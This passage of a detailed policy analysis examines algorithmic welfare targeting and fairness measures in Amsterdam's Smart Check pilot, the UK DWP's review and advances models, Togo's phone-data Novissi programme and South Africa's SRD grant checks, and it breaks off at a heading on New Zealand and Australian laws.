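The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. City staff also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients, at three meetings starting in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

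Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefit system and feared another scandal. This doesn't answer the argument about proportionality, which would apply even if the council were less emotional and the model unbiased. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, worried that officials could use the system to avoid responsibility, making mistakes harder to correct.

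The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and left their basic rejection of it unchanged.

### The bias tests

The city tried the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It used neither nationality nor gender, but other features evidently carried some of the same information.

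The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

Whether a model is biased also depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
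| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse than Dutch applicants on every measure except the false discovery rate, where Dutch applicants fare worse. The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency.

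### Why fairness measures conflict

A single formula connects the main measures within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **FPR** is the false positive rate, the share of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flags.
- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group whose applications deserve investigation.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the hit rate. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV.
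- **FNR** is the false negative rate, the share of applications deserving investigation that the model misses.

A hypothetical model has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 applicants, whose base rates are 10% and 20%. In the 10% group, 100 applications deserve investigation and the model finds 60 of them. Half of its flags are wrong, so it also flags 60 of the 900 people with nothing to investigate, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In the 20% group, it finds 120 of 200 and wrongly flags 120 of 800, a rate of 15%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the model misses the same share of faulty applications, but an innocent person in the 20% group is more than twice as likely to be investigated.

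The city could bring the 15% down to 6.7% by flagging fewer people in that group. If half of the flags were still wrong, the model would then find only about 53 of the 200 faulty applications there, compared with 60 of 100 in the other group. Amsterdam instead chose to equalise the false positive share. With 60 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants in each group, an innocent person's risk of being flagged would be 7.5% in the group with more faulty applications and 6.7% in the other, because the first group has fewer innocent people.

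The three rates can all be equal only if the groups have the same base rate, or if the model makes no wrong flags or finds nothing. Lighthouse goes further and says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The formula does not support that, because a model that is very unfair on several measures can improve on all of them, even when it cannot close every gap.

The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as investigation-worthy. With those base rates, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 43% for non-Dutch applicants, close to the actual 44%, even if the model had had the same hit rate and the same miss rate for both groups. But the base rates rested on officials' judgements. If officials more readily judged a non-Dutch applicant's file suspect, the higher base rate partly reflects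 their bias, and the formula cannot separate that bias from a real difference in error rates.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled the same way. Giving those 40 cases a weight of 1.25 and those 60 a weight of 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Swapping the weights for the remaining cases brings their totals to 50 as well. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so inferring nationality from other features does little to improve the model's predictions.

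On the test data, this worked for the groups the city had targeted. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost the same. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for parenthood and learned of this from the journalists.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that a model may treat migrants fairly as a whole but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Such combinations multiply quickly, and each one includes fewer people, so the city could never test them all.

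Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, and the city went ahead. Its entry in the national register of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, set out the safeguards. One enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another would investigate, and a third employee from a different department would decide. Staff received training against automation bias and could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. In the entry, the city also told the public that the model selected applications for investigation better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims were still in the entry in September 2025, two years after the city stopped using the model.

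The pilot ran for about three months in the spring and summer of 2023 (the register and Lighthouse give slightly different dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, flagged applicants faced real investigations. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

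Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher figure for women would be about 98. A gap at least that large would appear roughly 15% of the time even if men and women had the same true risk of being wrongly flagged.

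Sources also disagree about how directly the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, leaving nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers depends on how they had done with earlier applications.

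De Koning's team wanted about another year to refine the model. He accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

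### Two readings of the pilot

On one view, Amsterdam shows that testing works. The city looked for bias before and during live use, found it, and stopped after about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Robodebt's managers expanded their scheme without properly evaluating the pilot. Amsterdam's failure, which cost half a million euros and ended with a cancelled pilot, was cheap compared with any of these.

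The weak point in this account is that the model passed its tests before the pilot. Every approval, and the claims in the public register, relied on results that did not hold once the city used the model on new applicants. Some of those applicants were needlessly investigated before anyone discovered the problem. A city repeating the experiment would do better to run the model on new applications for a year, and investigate a random sample of the people it did not flag, before letting any score affect anyone.

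De Zwart and the Participation Council think that the city should never have started. De Zwart objects to judging people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, however well the model performs. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This is a serious alternative, because someone wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

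The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Amsterdam's model was still biased even though the city left those characteristics out.

The pilot is a stronger reason to drop this model than to reject all such models. The model flagged more people without finding faults in a larger share of them, which would have been reason enough to stop even without any bias. Nobody knows whether a higher threshold and better labels would have fixed that. The council's objection about proportionality does not depend on the pilot's results, but it applies just as much to the caseworkers who now choose whom to investigate. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the council has always said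 so.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called ending the pilot "a bit like no decision", since the city went back to a selection method that its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

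## Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review in the United Kingdom

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age who have a low income or no job. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays it, and since 2022 has been re-checking existing claims through its Targeted Case Review programme. In November 2026 the department confirmed it was testing a machine learning model to help choose claims to check. It has used another model since 2021 to flag suspicious requests for advance payments, and that model's record gives some idea of what to expect from the new one.

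### What happens in a review

A review starts when the department identifies a claim as possibly wrong. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the claimant may be getting too much or too little, or there may be fraud. Claimants have 14 days to send proof that they are entitled to the benefit, according to *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a Polish Express article on research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. They often have to find documents several years old, and they risk losing the benefit if they can't.

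Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, point out that claimants can be referred on suspicion of fraud just for failing to reply. Someone who never saw the message can therefore be referred in the same way as someone who is hiding something. If the review finds an overpayment, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recovers the money and may also prosecute or impose a penalty, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, a briefing by the Child Poverty Action Group.

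There seems to be no published figure for how long payments stop when a review goes badly. CPAG notes that in 2023 the department did not record how long it took to contact the people under review. Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab describes weeks of stress and the threat of lost income. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports the first empirical study of the reviews, but the 22 claimants interviewed are too few to show how often people lose money while they wait.

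It is also unclear how the department has chosen claims so far. Academics quoted on rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers, described a "risk-based system" that assessed every claim older than six months and suggested a sample for review. But in December 2024 a minister told Parliament that "algorithm driven risk scoring is not used" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). Both accounts could be true if staff used written criteria to pick whole categories of claims. This fits CPAG's report that the programme began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic.

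### What the 21% means

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, while the Administrative Fairness Lab says only 21% of them find a payment error. Both figures appear in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The lab's figure matches DWP's own figure for the programme's first three years, published in *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

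| Financial year | Reviews completed | Claims found incorrect | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

The 21% almost certainly describes reviews chosen without the new model. Most of the reviews took place before or soon after the minister's denial in December 2024. The National Audit Office audits government spending for Parliament. Its *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) later reported only one machine learning model in use across the department, the one for advances, with four more in development and testing. So 21% is the rate the new model has to beat, and it doesn't measure how well the model works. The National Audit Office also noted that the 20% for 2024–25 was lower than the department had expected.

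If 21% of reviews find an error, 790 of every 1,000 households reviewed go through a check that finds none. If the model raised that rate to 40%, a figure invented for illustration, the department could find more errors with the same number of reviews, or the same number of errors with fewer reviews.

| | 21% hit rate | 40%, same number of reviews | 40%, same number of errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
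| Reviews | 1,000 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Errors found | 210 | 400 | 210 |
| Households checked for nothing | 790 | 600 | 315 |

Claimants as a group would gain much more from the second option, but the department has strong reasons to prefer the first. It planned to have 5,930 full-time staff on the reviews, some of them from the outsourcing company TP, and wants to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. If the department carried out as many reviews a year as in 2024–25 and 40% of them found something, about 554,000 would still find nothing, down from about 736,000.

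The savings are also less certain than they appear. When staff find an overpayment, the department estimates how long it would have continued and counts the future payments it has prevented. For reviews up to March 2025, this method gives £1,168 million if all of the money is counted in the month when staff found the error, or £581 million if each prevented payment is counted only when it would have gone out, with the rest to follow in later years. Both figures depend on the assumed duration. The department plans to spend £300–400 million a year on the programme, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary report. Spending at that level would return about £2.25 to £3 for each pound, based on the £901 million that the more generous method gives for 2024–25. None of these figures includes the time that claimants spend looking for payslips.

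### The new model and the old answers

The model on trial helps officials decide which claims to review first. IBTimes UK reports that it does not decide who receives benefits, whose payments change or who loses a claim. A spokesperson promised that decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". Dame Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Some of the selection criteria will stay secret to protect the benefit system.

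A few weeks earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (a trait covered by equality law, such as age, race or disability). The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers. It said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

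That may be accurate if a review by an official does not count as a fraud investigation, but the question was broader. The department already had a model that estimated the probability of fraud and sent high-scoring requests to staff, and it had published a statistical analysis of the results.

### Who the advances model selects

New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first Universal Credit payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It once required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, according to its official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Now a trained classifier scores requests for risk as they come in, and staff examine the high-risk ones and approve or refuse them.

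DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), says that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random comparison sample. Its statistical annex describes that sample as high-risk and low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". This presumably means that the department drew the same fraction of each group, because if half the sample had been high-risk, the model's hit rate could have been at most twice the sample's. The ratio does not show how often the model is right. If 5% of the sample was fraudulent, the model's hit rate would be 14.5%, and more than five in six referrals would be wrong.

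The assessment compares how often the model referred claims from each group and how often staff then refused the payment, which counts as a correct referral. A value of 1 means a group has the same rate as its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
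| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem is with people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were correct much less often. If 30% of referrals were correct in the younger group, about 17% would be correct in the older group, and people in the older group would be about 3.3 times as likely to face a needless check. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so that figure matters little.

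Whether the model treated non-UK nationals fairly depends on the measure of fairness, as it did in Amsterdam. Its referrals were about equally accurate for UK and non-UK nationals, but it sent non-UK nationals through needless checks at more than twice the rate of UK nationals.

The department uses a weak test, treating a result as "good" when the two measures move in the same direction. Couples pass it because the model referred them slightly less often and was also right about them less often. But its referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct, which suggests it was still referring far too many of them.

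Too few of the people referred in the 2024–25 data had answered the department's equality questions for it to analyse disability, race or sex, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the model treats those groups fairly. People who reported an illness were referred about a third as often as others, but reporting an illness is not the same as having a disability in law. Press reports and campaigners often say that the department's tools over-select disabled people, and Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier analysis, from February 2024, found a disparity related to disability.

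The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it because of the results for age and nationality.

### Whether a person always decides

The department's safeguards for advances are better than those in the Dutch childcare case. Staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and randomly chosen low-risk ones. They see no score and don't know that a model sent the case, so they can't defer to it. Even Foxglove, which campaigns against such systems, accepts in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that the human caseworker appears to determine the outcome.

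This protects the decision that follows a referral, but the model still selects who has to go through the check. For an advance, the burden is usually small. People whom the model flagged and staff approved waited a median of one day longer than people whom no fraud control had flagged, although this figure leaves out anyone staff wrongly refused. A Targeted Case Review is much more demanding, because people have to provide old paperwork, meet a 14-day deadline and risk a fraud referral if they don't answer. A model that selects people for these reviews therefore has more power over their lives than the advances model does, even if staff make every later decision.

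Selection is also hard to challenge. Claimants can appeal a decision about payment, but someone who spends two weeks gathering documents and then passes the review has no adverse decision to appeal. The department's general privacy notice mentions AI, but staff who don't know that a model chose a case can't tell the claimant. Like the Dutch childcare officials, they also don't know what looked odd about the claim. Rules on automated decisions, including those in the UK's 2025 data law, are of limited help because they mainly cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

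A legal overview in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a tool used for another benefit, housing benefit. The tool gives every recipient a risk score and sends local authorities a list of claims to review. According to the overview, claimants could challenge such profiling under equality law, but they would first need to know about it.

### Secrecy as a defence against fraud

The department has long argued that openness would help criminals. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister said that fraudsters could use details of the advances algorithm and even the results of its trials. In the transparency record, the department withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the number of cases it handles, citing an exemption in freedom of information law.

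The argument is reasonable for the features and the threshold, because a gang that knew which details raised the score could change them on its next false claims. It is much weaker for results such as the hit rate or the share of each group wrongly referred, which nobody could use to avoid selection. The department's own conduct supports this distinction. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* recounts that the department first kept its fairness results out of its annual report, saying they could help fraudsters. After Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", the department agreed to publish its analyses, and the 2025 assessment followed.

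Secrecy is also harder to justify for the reviews, because they look for honest mistakes as well as fraud. Telling claimants which changes in their lives most often lead to wrong payments would help them avoid those mistakes.

Outsiders can inspect a secret model in confidence. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited the department and saw classified material on the advances model. IMA (2026) reports that the visit assured it that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor. This doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Amsterdam's model also left out nationality and still had a large gap between groups.

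The National Audit Office has warned that these tools could lead to discriminatory outcomes, as Public Law Project notes, but it has been more positive about the department's experiments in general. In October 2026 its report *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* praised the department for testing ideas before expanding them, and asked it to give staff clearer guidance on acceptable risk. One of the report's examples was a model that predicts which child maintenance arrangements may break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps 715 cases a month out of arrears. A mistaken selection does a family little harm, as with the outreach algorithm that de Zwart suggested to Amsterdam.

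### Looking for the agency's own mistakes

The reviews concentrate on claimants, although officials make expensive mistakes too. In 2024–25, errors by officials led to £1.0 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The committee found that the department's work on the causes of error had focused on claimants, even though official error is largely within its control. Because of flawed guidance, the department had also wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, and it pursued some of them for debts.

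American states have a stronger reason to look for their own errors. Under stricter federal rules, they face financial penalties if their food stamp programmes make too many payment errors, including errors caused by caseworkers as well as claimants. Marketplace reports that states are spending millions of dollars on AI systems to scan applications for possible mistakes before paying. Catching an error before payment can spare a family a later debt, whoever made the error. But Marketplace describes the systems as untested, and a state worried about penalties may be tempted to delay every application the software flags, leaving families without food money while staff check.

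## Emergency grants decided by algorithm in Togo and South Africa

Covid-19 put people out of work in 2020, and the governments of Togo and South Africa wanted to start paying large numbers of new recipients quickly. They let software decide who qualified, whereas the agencies in the previous cases used it to look for mistakes in claims they were already paying or about to pay. The case for automation is strongest in an emergency like this, because the realistic alternative may be no payment at all. The main danger is exclusion error, where someone who qualifies never gets the money.

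### How Novissi chose whom to pay

Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, more than half of them below the international poverty line. It launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020. The government had no register of household incomes, and its latest census, from 2011, did not record wealth. But its voter roll covered about 87% of adults and listed their occupations and home areas.

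Novissi therefore began with a fixed rule. People in and around the capital, Lomé, qualified if the roll listed them as having an informal occupation. They dialled a code on a basic phone, entered their details and received the money through their phone company's payment service, without having to meet an official. Women got about US$22.50 a month and men US$20. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

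The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, with help from the charity GiveDirectly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method, which they helped to design:

1. Researchers took a map that estimated the wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo from satellite images. They averaged the squares to rank the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and the programme covered the 100 poorest.
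2. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people who seemed to live in those cantons and spent about 40 minutes asking about their households and possessions. About 35% of the numbers led to a complete interview, and 8,915 interviews were usable.
3. The researchers turned the answers into a proxy means test, which estimates a household's standard of living from facts that are easy to observe.
4. They matched each person to records of how that person used their phone, supplied by Togo's two phone companies, and trained a model to predict the means test result from the phone records.
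5. The model scored every subscriber who had made a call or other outgoing transaction between March and September.
6. Voters from the 100 cantons dialled in to register, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimated wealth.

There was enough money for 29% of the people in these areas.

### What the phone records added

Suppose 1,000 phone users live in the eligible cantons and the programme can pay 290 of them, ideally the poorest. The table applies the error rates that Aiken and colleagues estimated for the rural programme.

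| Method | Poorest 290 who are paid | Exclusion error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal occupation, as in Lomé | 64 | 78% |
| Random choice | 87 | 70% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 96 | 67% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 113 | 61% |
| The poorest occupations | 119 | 59% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 136 | 53% |

The phone method did best, but still missed more than half of the poorest people. The Togolese government's original rule would have done worse than a lottery in the countryside. But officials designed that rule to find people whom the lockdown had stopped from working, so its poor result is less damning.

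According to the paper's abstract, the phone method reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with geographic targeting. These are relative reductions, and the range covers both the real rural programme and a simulated nationwide one. In the rural programme, going from 67% to 53% is a cut of 21%, and going from 61% to 53% is a cut of 13%. The 4% comes from the nationwide simulation, where the phone method missed 50% of the poor and targeting by canton missed 52%. Simply paying agricultural workers missed only 48% in that simulation, so machine learning did not always beat a simple rule.

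A full register of households would have allowed more accurate targeting than the phone method, but Togo didn't have one. In the nationwide simulation, the phone method's exclusion errors were 9% higher than those of an index of household possessions and 35% higher than those of a perfectly calibrated proxy means test. The 35% gap is probably too large, because real means tests go out of date. The phone method also became less accurate over time. When the model or phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10–14%, which removed most of the method's advantage over geographic targeting.

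The true exclusion error could also differ from 53%, because the rural evaluation used a proxy means test to determine who was poor. A phone survey is too short to measure household consumption directly. The test captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the researchers had trained the phone model to predict the test's scores.

Later evidence suggests that the method can work in other programmes too. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test of phone records in an anti-poverty programme called Targeting the Ultra-Poor. The test measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one, so guessing would score 0.5. Phone records scored 0.68, possessions 0.73 and consumption 0.71. Phone records combined with survey data scored 0.78, which favours using both when there is time for a survey.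 Visiting households costs money, though, and *AllotNet* (2026) cites a 2025 national-scale study by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues that compared the cost-effectiveness of phone-based targeting and a proxy means test.

### People the method could not see

Many poor people never completed registration, so the model never assessed them. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. This means about 29% of voters registered. Awareness seems to have varied greatly between places. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), based on fieldwork in three villages, reports that 37% of eligible voters had registered in one village and 0.83% in another, although both had the same phone-based targeting.

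People could register by putting their own SIM card in a borrowed phone, but a new card had no history to score. The programme could not match 27% of registrations to phone records, probably because people had bought new cards or rarely used their old ones.

Aiken and colleagues found that the phone-based ranking did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they checked only households with a phone number in the companies' records. In rural Togo, 33% of women own a phone, compared with 71% of men, so the programme as a whole can favour men even if the model ranks everyone in its data fairly.

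### South Africa's monthly test

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for unemployed adults. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million people with little or no income. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) described how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who gets the grant. The checks he described are fixed rules, with no sign of machine learning.

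1. People apply online. They declare that they lack means and answer questions, including how much money they received in the last month, counting gifts.
2. Software looks for them in the records of the tax service, the home affairs department, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. A match can lead to a refusal even if the record is old.
3. The agency checks with their bank how much money came into the account that month. If the total is above R624, it refuses the grant. If the bank and the databases disagree, the bank's answer wins.
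4. Anyone refused has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal, but may not submit any evidence that the agency did not have at the time of the application.

The agency repeats the checks every month, so a person can qualify in May and lose the grant in June.

In April 2022, the government made applications online-only and cut the income limit from R595 to R350 (a lawsuit later got it raised to R624). Between March and April, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the new digital process. But the approval rate was about 69% in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied, not because decisions became harsher. Some people presumably couldn't apply online,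 and others may have thought the lower limit ruled them out, but the totals don't separate the two groups.

The database checks also caused errors. A 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a National Treasury team suggested that the agency was falsely rejecting 35% of eligible claimants, about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, and did not count actual mistakes. The Treasury later defended the checks in court.

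### A gift that counts as income

A woman might earn R200 in a month from odd jobs and receive R500 from her brother to travel to a funeral.

| | Agency's test | High Court's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd jobs | R200 | R200 |
| Money from her brother | R500 | R0 |
| Total counted | R700 | R200 |
| Result against the R624 limit | Refused | Paid R370 |

She is R76 over the limit and loses the whole R370 grant, so her brother's R500 leaves her only R130 better off. If the R500 was a loan, she still has to pay it back, and borrowing it has cost her R370. Someone who lets a relative without a bank account use theirs can lose the grant in the same way.

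On appeal, her best evidence would be a message from her brother explaining the money. She could not attach it to the online form when she applied, and the rules do not let her add it afterwards. The tribunal therefore has the same R700 to go on as the software did. A person formally hears appeals, but for her the system works much like one in which the software decides alone.

### The High Court's ruling and the appeal

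The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case. The institute says 79 grant applicants provided affidavits. Twala ruled largely in the two groups' favour on 23 January 2025.

He accepted that a grant of this size needs protection against fraud, but objected that the government had used the safeguards to save money by keeping eligible people out. The government itself estimated that 18.3 million people qualified, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million. He saw no good reason to make these applicants use the internet when people claiming other grants could get help from staff in person. He thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date. The bank test, which the agency's own reports had called a "blunt instrument", ignored what each deposit was for.

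Under the ruling, income means regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support means regular money a person has a legal right to receive. Twala also ordered the government to accept applications at the agency's offices, allow new evidence on appeal, and plan increases in the grant and the income limit. The government had already conceded that its appeal process was too narrow. Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants were not getting their money each month, and he ordered a plan to fix that.

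The order went further than these reasons required. It struck down the database checks and the bank test altogether, which leaves the agency with the grant applicant's declaration and questionnaire. The applicants in the case had proposed a narrower alternative, in which the agency would ignore the bank results only until it had corrected specific faults, such as counting the same money twice within a household.

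Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, citing the case's complexity and the public interest in it. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, representing the agency, said human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis" with about 15 million people on the system. He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal the agency's decision. That answer is weak if they can't submit new evidence when they appeal. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people who can't afford a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach.

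The parties also disagreed about the cost. The Treasury's lawyer said the changes could cost R93–139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, replied that they wanted increases closer to inflation, and that the R20 rise in 2024 had cost only about R2 billion. He argued that if the government needed to limit the number of recipients, it should openly change who qualifies. allAfrica's *South Africa*, a report on the October 2026 budget statement, gives a lower Treasury estimate, in which the annual cost would rise from about R36 billion to as much as R74 billion if the ruling stands.

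The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is delaying its planned replacement until the court rules. It also plans to use a new data platform to check recipients against more public records. Unless those records are more up to date, the checks could produce more of the errors that Twala objected to.

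### Paying nobody, paying late or paying everyone

In 2020, Togo's government had neither the time nor the resources to build a register in the middle of the pandemic, so officials would not have made careful assessments even if it had decided against using phone records. It could have paid whole areas instead, as it did in one canton, Soudou, where everyone on the voter roll qualified and about 5,800 people received money. This approach needs no model and is easy to explain, but Togo could not afford it everywhere.

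The rural budget was about US$4 million for 154,238 registrants. Dividing it equally would give each registrant about $26, while paying only 29% of them would give each recipient about $89. Aiken and colleagues simulated both approaches, assuming that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. All the targeting methods did better than equal payments, provided officials chose the number of recipients well.

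This argument for targeting weakens when there is more money to spend. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses Togolese survey data to find the payments that would best reduce how far people fall below the poverty line. These policies withhold money only from households the data can reliably place above the line. When data are unreliable, a government with a reasonable budget should probably exclude only the people it is sure are above the line and pay the rest.

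South Africa faces the same choice on a larger scale. The government estimates that 18.3 million people qualify. Paying each of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, while spreading the present R36 billion among them would give each about R164 a month. The Treasury argued that removing the bank test would make the grant universal. But the agency could keep the test and ask applicants with high totals about their deposits instead of refusing them.

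Delay is a danger if officials have to examine everyone. Five minutes a month for each of the 15 million people on the system would take about 7,800 full-time staff. But officials could review only appeals. About 6.5 million people on the system are not receiving the grant, and if a tenth of them appealed each month and each appeal took 15 minutes, about 1,000 staff could handle the work. These times are guesses, but they suggest that van Eeden's warning applies to replacing the software, not to correcting its mistakes.

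Novissi would have needed another kind of appeal, because nobody can prove that their calling habits make them look richer than they are. A short questionnaire might have worked. In the nationwide simulation, a ten-question scorecard on topics such as schooling, possessions and sugar consumption missed 40% of the poor, while phone records missed 50%. However, people may answer less honestly when money depends on it. Togo had months to set up its rural programme, but South Africa has been running its grant for more than six years and already has offices where staff help people apply for other grants. It can no longer justify a closed appeal by pointing to an emergency.

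## New Zealand and Australian laws that let computers decide benefits

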